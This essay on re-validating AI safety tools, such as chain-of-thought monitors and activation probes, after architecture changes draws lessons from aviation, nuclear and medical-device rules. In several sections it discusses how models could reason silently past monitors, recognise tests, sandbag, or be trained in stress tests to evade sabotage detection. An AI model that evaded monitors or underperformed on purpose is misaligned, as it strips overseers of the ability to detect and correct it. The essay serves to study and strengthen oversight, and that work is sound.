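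These settings matter more as architectures become more varied. A tester can run DiffusionGemma for a fixed 48 steps or let it stop when its confidence is high enough, and the number of loops strongly affected the scores of Geiping and colleagues' model. Some settings may not be available. Developers can't control the length of reasoning in either Gemma 4 or DiffusionGemma, so the researchers couldn't compare the two at equal lengths, the way OpenAI compared Astra and Sol.

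If a test for dangerous capabilities underestimates what a model can do, the developer could release the model without protections it needs. A report of such a test should therefore give the settings along with the score, and explain what the testers did to get the best performance from an unfamiliar architecture.

### What experts expect to last

*Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), the most systematic survey of expert opinion on these tools, predates Astra. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and no method they considered secure enough to replace the others.

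They consider the chain of thought the most informative source, but also one under significant pressure. Watching only what a model does provides a minimum level of oversight, but it works best when harmful actions are easy to recognize as harmful. They call methods that look inside the model a promising backstop. Companies have started to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced techniques are still too immature for most safety-critical uses. Many of the experts thought that training models to be honest and forthcoming could eventually become central to oversight. Most of that work is at an early stage, and it might not hold up outside the situations used in training.

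The tools that depend least on architecture tend to reveal the least about a model's intentions. A monitor that reads only actions would work with any model that acts through ordinary software. Probes and autoencoders could recover some of the information that a chain-of-thought monitor loses, but they need the most rebuilding after a change of architecture.

Taylor and colleagues also discuss changes to memory. Future systems might store notes as vectors instead of text, and they might also keep updating their weights between sessions. These updates would affect every tool, because the model in use would no longer be quite the same as the model that passed the tests.

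The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning at all. Vectors carry far more information than tokens, but the DiffusionGemma researchers point out that models learn to reason in language so thoroughly during pretraining that moving them away from it may take a lot more training. The experts also disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have. If models do, a probe for a human concept could keep working in tests and still miss what matters.

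In a personal comment on the work, Taylor described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and asked researchers to find out which monitors are likely to fail together. A developer with a new architecture would benefit from knowing this, because a probe is a useful backup for a chain-of-thought monitor only if the change that weakens one leaves the other intact. None of the transfer studies tested both on the same pair of models. AISI adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

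| Tool | What it assumes about the model | Evidence on other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Hard reasoning passes through readable text | DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on six test sets; six others, including those on sandbagging and lying, allowed no comparison |
| Logit lens | Internal numbers resemble the codes for tokens | Worked between DiffusionGemma's denoising steps but poorly within them; worked on CODI |
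| Newly trained probe | The property shows up as a pattern in the activations | About as accurate on Mamba as on a matched transformer in 2024 |
| Probe moved from another model | Both models arrange the information in similar ways | Kept 94% to 99.5% of its advantage for properties of the prompt, far less for sycophancy; little evidence on hybrids alone |
| Sparse autoencoder | The model stores information in the form that the tool expects | Needed a new design for recurrent memory, which worked on small models and failed on a larger one |
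| Steering | Testers know which activations to change | Often weaker on Mamba and RWKV; some methods needed new targets |
| Refusal and alignment tests | The model writes in order and reacts to the test's pressure or temptation | DiffusionGemma's audit didn't test refusals; five test sets failed because at least one model barely reacted |
| Capability evaluation | Testers can get the model to do its best | The same benchmarks run on any model, but prompts, software and settings can make a new design look weaker than it is |

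## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine handle a change of design

AI developers know little about how well their safety tools work on a new architecture, and few rules require them to find out. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have long had to decide how much of an approval still holds after a product changes. Some of their rules would suit AI models fairly well, especially rules that cover the tests as well as the product. But these industries have agreed on measures of failure, such as fatal crashes per million flights, while AI has no agreed measure for a model that deceives its overseers.

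### Aviation's changed product rule

In the United States, an aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which shows that the design meets the safety rules. The rules get stricter over time, so a maker can save work by changing an old design and keeping it under the old rules. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) responded to a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with several changes to approved designs. A 2013 FAA notice with the same title explains that small changes had been adding up to significant differences from the original product.

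The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, starts from a strict default. The change, and every area it affects, must meet the rules in force on the day the maker applies. The maker can use an older version of a rule in three situations:

- The FAA finds that the change isn't significant.
- The FAA finds that the change doesn't affect the area in question.
- The FAA finds that meeting the newer rule would add little to safety or be impractical.

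The FAA also considers earlier design changes, which makes it harder to pass off a large redesign as a series of small ones. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if "the assumptions used for certification" no longer hold. If a feature is so unusual that the existing rules don't cover it properly, the FAA adds special conditions. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the maker needs a new type certificate if a redesign is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again.

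A rule for AI models could copy the strict default and the automatic trigger for broken assumptions. The FAA's role would be harder to copy. The FAA decides whether an exception applies, and the maker can't sell the changed aircraft as certified until the FAA agrees. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI developer decides whether a new model is "similarly safe" to an old one, and the AI Office can object afterwards. Aviation also has a long list of detailed, numbered requirements that a new design must meet, while most of the requirements for AI models are general duties to assess and reduce risk.

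### What the 737 MAX showed about old assumptions

Boeing's 737 MAX was a derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. The MAX had new engines and a new software function, MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

In October 2018, MCAS sent Lion Air Flight 610 into a dive because of a faulty reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. All 189 people on board died, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of Indonesia's final accident report. Another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed the following March.

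The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had not doubted that the MAX qualified as a derivative.

The rule directed their attention to the change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS didn't affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The panel recommended that the FAA extend the process to "areas affecting a change". A review could miss a chain-of-thought monitor in much the same way. Looping a model's layers doesn't alter the monitor's software, so a developer that examined only the parts it had changed would leave the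 monitor out.

The panel also found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough whether they suited the new one. One assumption, taken from FAA guidance, was that pilots who felt high control forces would immediately act to reduce them. The crews in the two accidents didn't respond this way. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, noted that the FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how pilots would react to several alerts at once. It called for better ways to validate these assumptions.

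When Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, the changed product rule already made a change automatically significant if it invalidated the assumptions behind the original certification. This rule helps only if the assumptions are checked, and nobody tested them well enough on the MAX.

Boeing also changed MCAS during the project. It designed the system for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive, without consistently updating the safety assessments. Separate groups within the FAA each received only part of the information about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded further analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. An AI regulator that knew only that a model had "architectural changes" would be no better able to ask the right questions.

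Old assumptions were only part of the cause of the accidents. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing's part alone would not have led to the crash. The other factors included lapses in maintenance and crew coordination. The international panel also relied on preliminary accident reports. The case therefore supports the fairly narrow lesson for AI that a company and its regulator can both follow a rule about changed designs and still miss an assumption that is no longer true.

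### A proposal to define when assumptions fail

The FAA had planned to update the changed product rule by the end of 2025, according to Aviation Daily's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. By August 2026 the rule's text had not changed, but an advisory committee had suggested a clearer definition of the assumptions used for certification.

Current FAA guidance describes these assumptions as the evaluations and decisions that led to the original approval. In its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee found this hard to apply consistently and noted a perception that people used it as a "wild card" to classify changes as significant. The committee would define the assumptions as the conditions under which the maker showed that the aircraft met the rules, including the aircraft's system architecture, behaviour and intended use.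 A change would invalidate them if it created or altered hazards so much that the maker could no longer use its original "compliance approach", for example because the change required new test methods. One of the committee's examples is a switch from mechanical controls to fly-by-wire, where electronic signals link the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces.

This definition would suit AI models because it makes the significance of a change depend on whether the old tests still work. A looped transformer could count as a significant change even if its benchmark scores matched its predecessor's. The committee also distinguishes between reusing a test method and reusing its old results, so a developer might be able to keep its method for testing monitors but have to repeat the tests.

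The definition is circular, which would cause more trouble in AI than in aviation. Somebody has to check an old test to know that it no longer works. An engineer can see that a test for cables and pulleys won't work for electronic controls. The weakening of a chain-of-thought monitor isn't visible in this way, so a developer could sincerely report that its old approach still applied.

### What a nuclear operator has to ask before changing a plant

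Nuclear plant operators constantly replace pumps, update procedures and rerun calculations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't review every change in advance, so it lets operators make many of them without prior approval. Under the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator needs a licence amendment first if the change requires new technical specifications in the licence, or if the answer to any of eight questions is yes.

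The questions compare the changed plant with its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses showing that it is safe. The right-hand column below gives a possible version of each question for a developer that has looped its model's layers.

| Would the change... | Closest question about a looped transformer |
|---|---|
| make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent? | Is the model more likely to cause a harm the developer has already assessed? |
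| make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely? | Is the CoT monitor more likely to miss something? |
| make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse? | Could the same harm do more damage? |
| make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse? | Could the model do more damage when the monitor misses something? |
| make a different type of accident possible? | Could the model cause harm in a way the developer hasn't considered? |
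| make possible a malfunction of safety equipment with a different result? | Could the monitor fail in a new way, such as by reading a log that no longer contains the plan? |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | No clear equivalent |
| depart from a method of evaluation in the report? | Has the developer changed the tests behind its safety case? |

The last question is unusual because it concerns the analysis rather than the plant. Changing any part of a method counts as a departure unless the new results are essentially the same or conservative. Switching to another method also counts if the NRC hasn't approved that method for the purpose. The NRC's staff proposed this question in 1999. Its advisers wanted to allow "a minimal departure", according to a letter published by the NRC, but the current rule has no such exception.

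The eighth question applies only when an operator changes the method, so on its own it would slow down the more careful AI developer. A developer that moved to a looped transformer and replaced its old monitor with a better one might have to answer yes and wait for approval, while one that kept the old monitor could answer no.

The second and sixth questions would do more to catch silent invalidation, provided the rules counted a monitor as safety equipment. The definition of a "change" would also help, because it includes anything that affects "an evaluation that demonstrates that intended functions will be accomplished". Under a similar rule, a developer who added the loop without changing the tests would still have to consider whether the loop affected its evidence.

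The operator answers the questions itself, but it must keep a written explanation of why a change didn't need approval, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. An AI developer could easily do the same, which would put its reasons for not retesting a monitor on record before anything went wrong.

The NRC (1997) describes § 50.59 as a threshold for when an operator needs approval, not a test of whether a change is safe, so a change that crosses it may still be harmless. The NRC began reviewing the rule after finding in 1995 that Millstone Unit 1 had been refuelling in a way that didn't match the assumptions in its own safety report. The rule was already decades old, so requiring operators to check changes against written assumptions doesn't guarantee that they will.

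### Changes that a medical regulator approves in advance

Software that helps doctors read scans or monitor patients may improve every time its maker retrains it. If each new version needed separate approval, patients would wait longer for improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again.

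Suppose a company sells software that flags possible tumours on lung scans and wants to retrain it every year. Its plan might specify where the new scans will come from, and require each version to find at least as many confirmed tumours as the last one without raising more false alarms. If a new version failed, the company couldn't release it under the plan. Extending the software to look for heart disease would also fall outside the plan, and might need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the FDA's guidance covers when a change still requires a new application. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

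For AI models generally, the most useful part of a change control plan is that the company chooses its test and pass mark before it has a new version to sell. The plan would also have to state the limit and the measure that OpenAI left out of its promise about monitoring.

The approach works best for changes that a maker can describe in advance. A developer could plan to run a looped model with two, three or four loops, and test the monitor at each setting. Writing a test plan for an architecture that nobody has invented yet would be much harder. A medical device also has a stated use, and doctors can often confirm the right answer with a biopsy or a follow-up scan. A general-purpose model has no such limited use, and developers have no comparable way to confirm whether it was scheming.

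### Checking the tool as well as the product

Aircraft software has to pass many checks before it flies, and other software now performs many of them. A faulty checking program could miss an error in the flight software and still report a pass. The aviation industry deals with this through tool qualification, which means showing that a tool can do what its user relies on it to do.

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a developer must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step if nobody checks the tool's output. The companion standard DO-330, published in 2011, explains how. The work required depends on how critical the software is and what the tool could do wrong. A tool that writes flight code could insert an error, so it must meet stricter requirements than a tool that could only fail to detect one. The requirements for a checking tool can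 also rise if the developer uses its results to justify skipping other checks.

A tool's qualification covers only a particular use. Before using the tool on another project, the developer has to consider whether the tool, its operating environment or the demands on it have changed in ways that matter, and repeat the affected parts of the qualification. US nuclear rules are similar. The eCFR's *Subpart C—Design and Analysis Requirements* requires operators to qualify the computer codes that model a plant's physical behaviour, and the qualification must cover the conditions in which they will use the codes.

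Tool qualification is the closest of these practices to re-validation. Under this approach, a claim that a monitor works is incomplete unless it specifies the model and the purpose. The rule about skipping other checks is also relevant to AI, because a developer may cite a chain-of-thought monitor as a reason to restrict a model less.

An AI monitor is harder to qualify than a tool for checking flight software. Such a tool has a precise specification, so engineers can plant known errors and count how many it finds. AI developers can only imitate this with staged misbehaviour, which may not resemble real misbehaviour. A model might also recognise a qualification test and behave differently in it, which flight software can't do.

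### Rules that don't assume one kind of reactor

The NRC developed nearly all its requirements around one technology, the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as a coolant. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that many newer designs don't fit these requirements well. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework that would apply to any reactor. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants can still use the older pathways instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

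Part 53 mostly sets out what a plant has to achieve and leaves the applicant to show how. The eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires an analysis of the risks to public health, with overall measures of risk that meet targets acceptable to the NRC. It doesn't refer to water, fuel rods or any other feature of a particular design. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which supports advanced reactors, argued while the rule was still a draft that such a measure would show that new plants were as safe as existing ones that meet the NRC's Safety Goals, but that it should not be the only measure.

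The new framework has its own test for changes, in the NRC's *§ 53.1550 Evaluating changes to facility*. It keeps the question about methods of evaluation, but an operator can now also switch to a method allowed under an NRC-endorsed industry standard. Several of the other questions now depend on the plant's calculated risk. An operator also needs approval for a change that more than minimally weakens defence in depth. A similar condition would be useful for AI because it would cover the loss of one safeguard even when others remained and no harm had followed.

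Part 53 is too new for anyone to know how well it works. When the Nuclear Innovation Alliance wrote its comments, nearly all applicants for new reactors were still using the older pathways.

Even if Part 53 works well, AI regulators couldn't simply copy it, because the NRC could write rules that don't depend on reactor type only by relying on quantities that mean the same thing in every reactor. A dose of radiation does the same harm whichever design released it. Another such quantity is k-effective, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, which is 1 when a chain reaction just sustains itself. Part 53 normally requires a plant to have a system that detects accidental chain reactions in nuclear material outside the operating reactor. The operator can omit this system if it shows, with 95% probability and 95% confidence, that k-effective will stay below 0.95, and provides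 radiation monitors where it stores fuel.

Measures of AI oversight don't carry over between designs in this way. For example, an instruction to answer immediately tests different abilities in DiffusionGemma and in an ordinary transformer. AI also has no accident record like aviation's. In the five years before the MAX review, there was about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and a regulator can ask whether a new aircraft makes that rate worse. Nobody knows how often today's models successfully deceive their overseers, so a developer asked whether a loop would cause "more than a minimal increase" would have no baseline.

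## Whether developers should have to re-validate safety tools

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have to consider whether their old evidence still covers a changed design. The argument for giving AI developers a similar duty goes like this:

1. A safety commitment is worth no more than the tool behind it.
2. The developer validated that tool on earlier models.
3. A change of architecture can weaken the tool without setting off the existing triggers for new tests.
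4. Only the developer can see the change and test its effects in time.
5. Therefore the developer should have to re-validate the tool after such a change.

The premises are mostly right, although a commitment often has several tools behind it and outsiders can do some of the testing. The conclusion is weaker, because greater capability and new training methods also make these tools less reliable. A duty to re-validate them only when the architecture changes would miss much of the problem.

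### How well the premises hold up

Some safety arguments depend almost entirely on one tool. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a safety case in two parts. The developer first shows that its model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would detect any dangerous capability the chain of thought adds. Latent reasoning threatens both parts, because the model can do more without writing its reasoning down and may leave the dangerous steps out of what it does write.

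Other commitments rely on more than one tool. Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but in OpenAI's tests, a monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught nearly all the sabotage. A commitment is therefore only as reliable as its tools combined, and a developer with limited time should re-validate the tools that commitments depend on most.

Validations can go out of date quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. This was accurate for the models it had tested, but it did not hold for Astra six months later. OpenAI noticed the change because it had promised to repeat the measurement in its system cards.

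In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) strengthened the evidence that architecture can weaken monitoring. It examined two rough indicators of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it controls the one it writes. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. In September, Korbak and Pachocki had both said that architecture changes weren't behind the decline in monitorability. The November findings don't show that they were wrong about Astra, but the findings fit the suspicion that a loop mainly helps a model do more reasoning outside its chain of thought.

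In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion of how AI companies might limit latent reasoning, one participant suggests that a new architecture could at first have no effect on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but make that ability grow faster with each generation. A test on the first looped model would then find nothing wrong. By the time the trend was clear, the company might have built several models on the design and be unwilling to give it up. A developer should therefore repeat the test on later models, even if the architecture hasn't changed again.

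Outsiders can sometimes see that a model has become harder to monitor, so the developer is not always the only one who can see the change and test it in time. AISI measured Astra's jump in silent reasoning before the release, and two days after the release TNW (2026) quoted Ryan Greenblatt's remark that Astra seemed to solve hard maths problems "entirely in its head". But AISI depended on access that OpenAI chose to give, and it ran short of time. The public learned about the loop from a leak. Outsiders can rarely find out why a model has become harder to monitor, and they can do nothing before the developer trains it.

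### Why voluntary testing may not be enough

OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability and published the bad results even though no law required it to, so a sceptic could fairly ask why developers need a legal duty to re-validate safety tools.

One reason to require re-validation is that the next developer may otherwise choose not to do it. Testing a monitor takes time and can produce a result that delays a release or is awkward to publish. Under California's law, a company that promises to re-validate its monitors also takes on a legal risk that a less careful rival avoids by not promising. Requiring all large developers to re-validate would remove that disadvantage.

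The people who interpret re-validation results have often spent months on the model and want to release it, and the results will seldom be clear-cut. If a monitor caught 93% of staged sabotage on the old model and catches 88% on the new one, a team under pressure can easily find reasons to call the difference noise. A rule that sets the test and the pass mark in advance makes this harder.

Some lawyers want to go further than a duty to re-validate. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that advances in AI capabilities "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". A duty to re-validate would force a developer to find out how much scrutability it had lost, but the developer could still accept the loss and release the model. That freedom makes the duty easier to justify while the evidence on architecture is so incomplete, but it also means the duty would do little good unless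 somebody with influence over the release saw the result.

### The objection that architecture is the wrong trigger

Monitors get weaker even when the architecture stays the same. Guan, Wang and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitorability might be fragile to new training procedures, new data and continued scaling. AISI has since reported a decline in monitorability.

This may be largely because base models (models before their later training) keep getting better at predicting text. Researchers measure this with perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that whenever perplexity improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning.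 OpenAI found the same, and expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Although the mistake had nothing to do with architecture, the company clearly needed to check its monitors again.

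Those who want a new architecture to trigger re-validation can reply that a gradual decline is easier to manage than a sudden one. Companies can plot silent reasoning against perplexity and predict roughly where the next model will fall, but adding a loop to the architecture can break that trend in a single release. The developer also chooses the architecture before training starts, when it can still easily change the design, whereas no company is going to give up better text prediction.

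That reply justifies paying extra attention to architecture, but not ignoring other changes. If a monitor misses sabotage, the harm is the same whether a loop or a better base model caused the miss. The duty to re-validate should therefore cover any change that could plausibly weaken a tool, with architectural changes among those that need a closer look.

OpenAI's response to the accidental grading is a good example of what the broader duty would involve. The company checked the affected models and found no clear reduction in monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It then published its analysis, which an outside reviewer assessed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have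 caused.

### What it would cost

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the task. Suppose a monitor caught 95% of known misbehaviour on the old model, and the developer wants to find out whether that share, called recall, has fallen to 85% on the new one. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The number of known cases it needs from each model is about:

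n ≈ [1.645 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 110

Here 0.9 is the average of the two recall rates, 1.645 corresponds to the limit on false alarms, 0.84 corresponds to the chance of noticing a real fall, and 0.1 is the size of the fall. A company that trains frontier models can easily run 110 cases.

The developer needs many more cases to detect a smaller drop, about 340 per model for a fall from 95% to 90%. A case counts only if the model misbehaves, so if the new model misbehaves in one run out of ten, collecting 110 cases takes about 1,100 runs. Slight variations on one scenario also provide much less information than the same number of different scenarios.

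A monitor may detect sabotage well but deliberate underperformance badly, so the developer would have to test each kind of misbehaviour separately. If the monitor has not got worse, ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The developer would need a stricter standard for each test, and therefore more test cases.

Building the test cases takes the most work, and developers can share some of it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests, the code for the score, and a way to make tests based on altered prompts less sensitive to noise. Published tests can end up in training data, though, so a developer would still need some private ones.

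The more serious cost objection is that if every unusual model required a safety study, researchers might stick to ordinary transformers even when another architecture would be safer. Some people who have studied small looped models suspect that they could be easier to interpret, because each loop has to leave the model's internal state in a form that the model could turn into words. A burdensome requirement might discourage the research that would show whether this is true.

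An exemption for small models would solve most of this. A looped model with three billion parameters poses little danger, and research on it helps everyone else. Developers near the frontier should measure monitorability anyway, because they can't otherwise follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice on choosing architectures.

A bad result doesn't necessarily mean that the developer has to give up the model's level of ability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that thinks for longer can sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor. The longer thinking takes extra computing power each time someone uses the model, which could be expensive for a popular product but might be acceptable for the riskiest uses.

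### Trade secrets and the spread of capabilities

Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to keep their architectures secret. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued after the Astra leak that disclosing how a company trains or runs its frontier models helps others catch up. He wanted such disclosures to require an extraordinary public interest. If looping makes powerful models cheaper, a detailed public report on a looped model's monitorability could lead less careful developers to copy the architecture.

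However, a developer can re-validate its monitor without publishing anything. It could send the results to a regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality, and a public version could give the monitor's recall on the old and new models without explaining what had changed. Pachocki disclosed a rough limit on Astra's depth without revealing how many times it loops.

A company that reported a sharp rise in silent reasoning would still reveal to its rivals that something interesting had happened. But rivals learn much the same from benchmarks and former employees, and in Astra's case a journalist found out before the model was released. Concern about secrecy is a good reason to redact reports carefully, but it does little to justify not testing.

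### Models that recognise the test

A model that detects signs of a test might write out its plans more fully than it would in real use. The monitor would then seem more effective than it is, and the developer would have new evidence for a false conclusion. This could be worse than having only old evidence, because people would at least know that evidence was old.

Developers could reduce the problem by measuring what the model can do when it tries to evade the monitor. The post that opens *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes this as a condition for using a model inside the company. Testers would give the model an ordinary task and a difficult act of sabotage to carry out in secret, and try hard to help it succeed. The company would use the model only if the monitor still caught the sabotage. The monitor could use any interpretability technique that the company uses in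 practice.

The model's own inclinations matter much less in such a test, because the testers have told it to misbehave. The hard part is deciding how much help to give it. The post suggests training current models directly to evade the monitor, since they would probably still fail. The post describes this as too strict for later models, and suggests applying only as much pressure as they might realistically encounter in ordinary training.

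A model could still spoil the test by evading the monitor less well than it can. This is a realistic concern, because OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't tell if Astra was deliberately doing badly. A successful evasion therefore shows that the monitor can be evaded, but if the monitor catches the model every time, the developer learns only that the model couldn't evade it or didn't try.

No test of behaviour fully solves this, which is a good reason to use some evidence that the model can't influence. One example is opaque serial depth, which an engineer calculates from the design, so the model's behaviour doesn't affect it. A low depth makes a good test result more believable, because it limits how much the model could have planned without visible reasoning. Developers should be more suspicious of a perfect score when the depth is high.

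### Testing after training may come too late

A participant in the same discussion who tentatively supports the post's proposal objects to relying on test results alone. By the time a company can test a frontier model, it has already paid to train it. If the result is bad, the company has to improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the problem, and undoing a change of architecture means training the model again. The participant expects companies to choose something cheaper, such as a little fine-tuning to "fix" monitorability, and then to argue about whether it worked. A promise not to train latent-reasoning models would avoid that argument because it would apply before the company spent the money.

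The participant also points out that tests cover only the misbehaviour that testers think of. People who read chains of thought sometimes find things that nobody was looking for, and a good score on a set of sabotage tasks is little help in judging how much of that ability has been lost.

The post's author replies that a new technique is easier to remove from the next model once there is clear evidence that it does harm. Both sides have a point, because a ban without evidence would be hard to defend to engineers with a faster model, but evidence that arrives after training may change only the model after next. The best time to test is probably before full-scale training, on prototypes that are large enough to show the effect but that developers could still abandon.

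The participant would combine a limit on architecture with a commitment on monitorability, and suggests that companies could promise to report monitorability results rather than reach a fixed score. A required score gives companies a reason to game the test. Without one, they could also publish results from tests that are informative but too rough to use in deciding whether a model goes ahead. Redwood Research has worked out a similar plan in some detail.

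### Redwood Research's proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) appeared on 10 September, a week after Astra's release. It covers models that might reason latently and agents that might communicate through internal states instead of text. Redwood Research proposes disclosure rather than a ban. Companies would publish three kinds of information so that scientists could debate how much monitorability is worth giving up for better performance.

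The first is a regular report on architecture. Each company would publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across its most capable models, including the largest depth in significant use and the depth of the models its staff use most. It would also publish its method of calculation and apply it to open models for comparison.

An outside evaluator would verify the report, but wouldn't necessarily see the architecture. Interviewing employees could be enough, if they also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. Lying would be risky because many engineers would know the truth, but this approach might not catch an honest mistake in the calculation.

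Depth gives little information about how agents communicate, so companies would ideally also describe in general terms how their agents exchange information. The description would cover whether agents communicate using internal states, whether they store shared memories in that form, and whether one agent receives some of another's cached activations.

Companies could also report how a new method affects reasoning without a chain of thought, compared with its effect on general capability. Suppose past models gained about 6 points on a scale of this silent reasoning for every 10 points of general capability. A new architecture that gained 15 points for the same 10 would be improving silent reasoning far more than expected from the past trend. Redwood Research suggests reporting this comparison alongside depth or instead of it.

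Companies would also publish their evidence and views on how monitorable their leading models are and how this varies with architecture and training. Ideally, they would run stress tests too. They could redact intellectual property from what they publish, but outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the companies had described them accurately, run their own experiments and report to the public.

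Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining how it identifies architectures that allow more latent reasoning, what evidence would convince it that one of them doesn't reduce monitorability, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood Research also wants companies to indicate roughly how heavily they are investing in these designs, for example by giving the share of research computing power and the number of researchers involved. Companies would probably resist this disclosure more than anything else in the proposal, because it would reveal to competitors which designs a company expects to work.

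The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, even if the company never planned to release it. In September 2026, that meant any model at least as good as the best one available to the public in March. The reports would include research prototypes because outside scientists have to keep up with new designs, and because it costs a company less to drop an unmonitorable design early.

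Under Redwood Research's proposal, companies would share evidence regularly, perhaps every six months, and possibly also when a new architecture or training method produced a leading model with much greater depth. The extra review matters because a company can train, release and replace a model in less than six months. But Redwood Research doesn't define how much greater the depth has to be.

The proposal accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it. It has two larger gaps. Participation would be voluntary, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. The proposal also covers only monitorability, so a developer could follow all of it and still rely on activation probes or capability evaluations that no longer suited its new model.

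### Four possible triggers

A legal duty to re-validate would need a clear trigger. The trigger could be every new model, a rise in opaque serial depth, any feature on a list of worrying designs, or a failed transfer test, in which the developer tries its existing tool on the new model and finds that the tool does worse. Each trigger works well in an obvious case, such as when a company replaces its transformer with a model that reasons entirely in its activations. The table compares the triggers on five harder cases.

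| Change | Every new model | Rise in depth | List of features | Failed transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary layers | Yes | Only if small rises add up | No | If the loss is big enough to measure |
| Looping at equal depth | Yes | No | Yes, perhaps needlessly | If the monitor does worse |
| Memory stored as activations | Not if added to an existing model | Yes | Yes | If the test covers several sessions |
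| Distillation from a latent-reasoning model | Yes | No | Only if the list covers training sources | If the test can expose a hidden code |
| Agents that share internal states | Not if they are existing models | Sometimes | Yes | If the test uses several agents |

Adding layers lets a model do more computation without writing it out, but only a little more at a time. Suppose a rule required re-validation when a model was at least 50% deeper than the one before. A developer that released one model a year, each 22% deeper than the last, would never have to re-validate, although depth would more than double in four years. The rule should instead compare the new model with the last one on which the developer validated its tools. The developer would then have to re-validate in the third year, when depth had grown by about 80%.

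The effect of looping at equal depth is more disputed. A company might replace 64 layers with 32 layers that run twice. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* endorses the view that the looped model is no harder to monitor, since the depth is the same. Others suspect that looping helps silent reasoning more than depth suggests, because the model can look up memorised facts again when it returns to its early layers. Nobody has compared such a pair at the frontier. Until someone does, a short test can settle the matter for a particular model, but a re-validation trigger based only on depth would never prompt that test.

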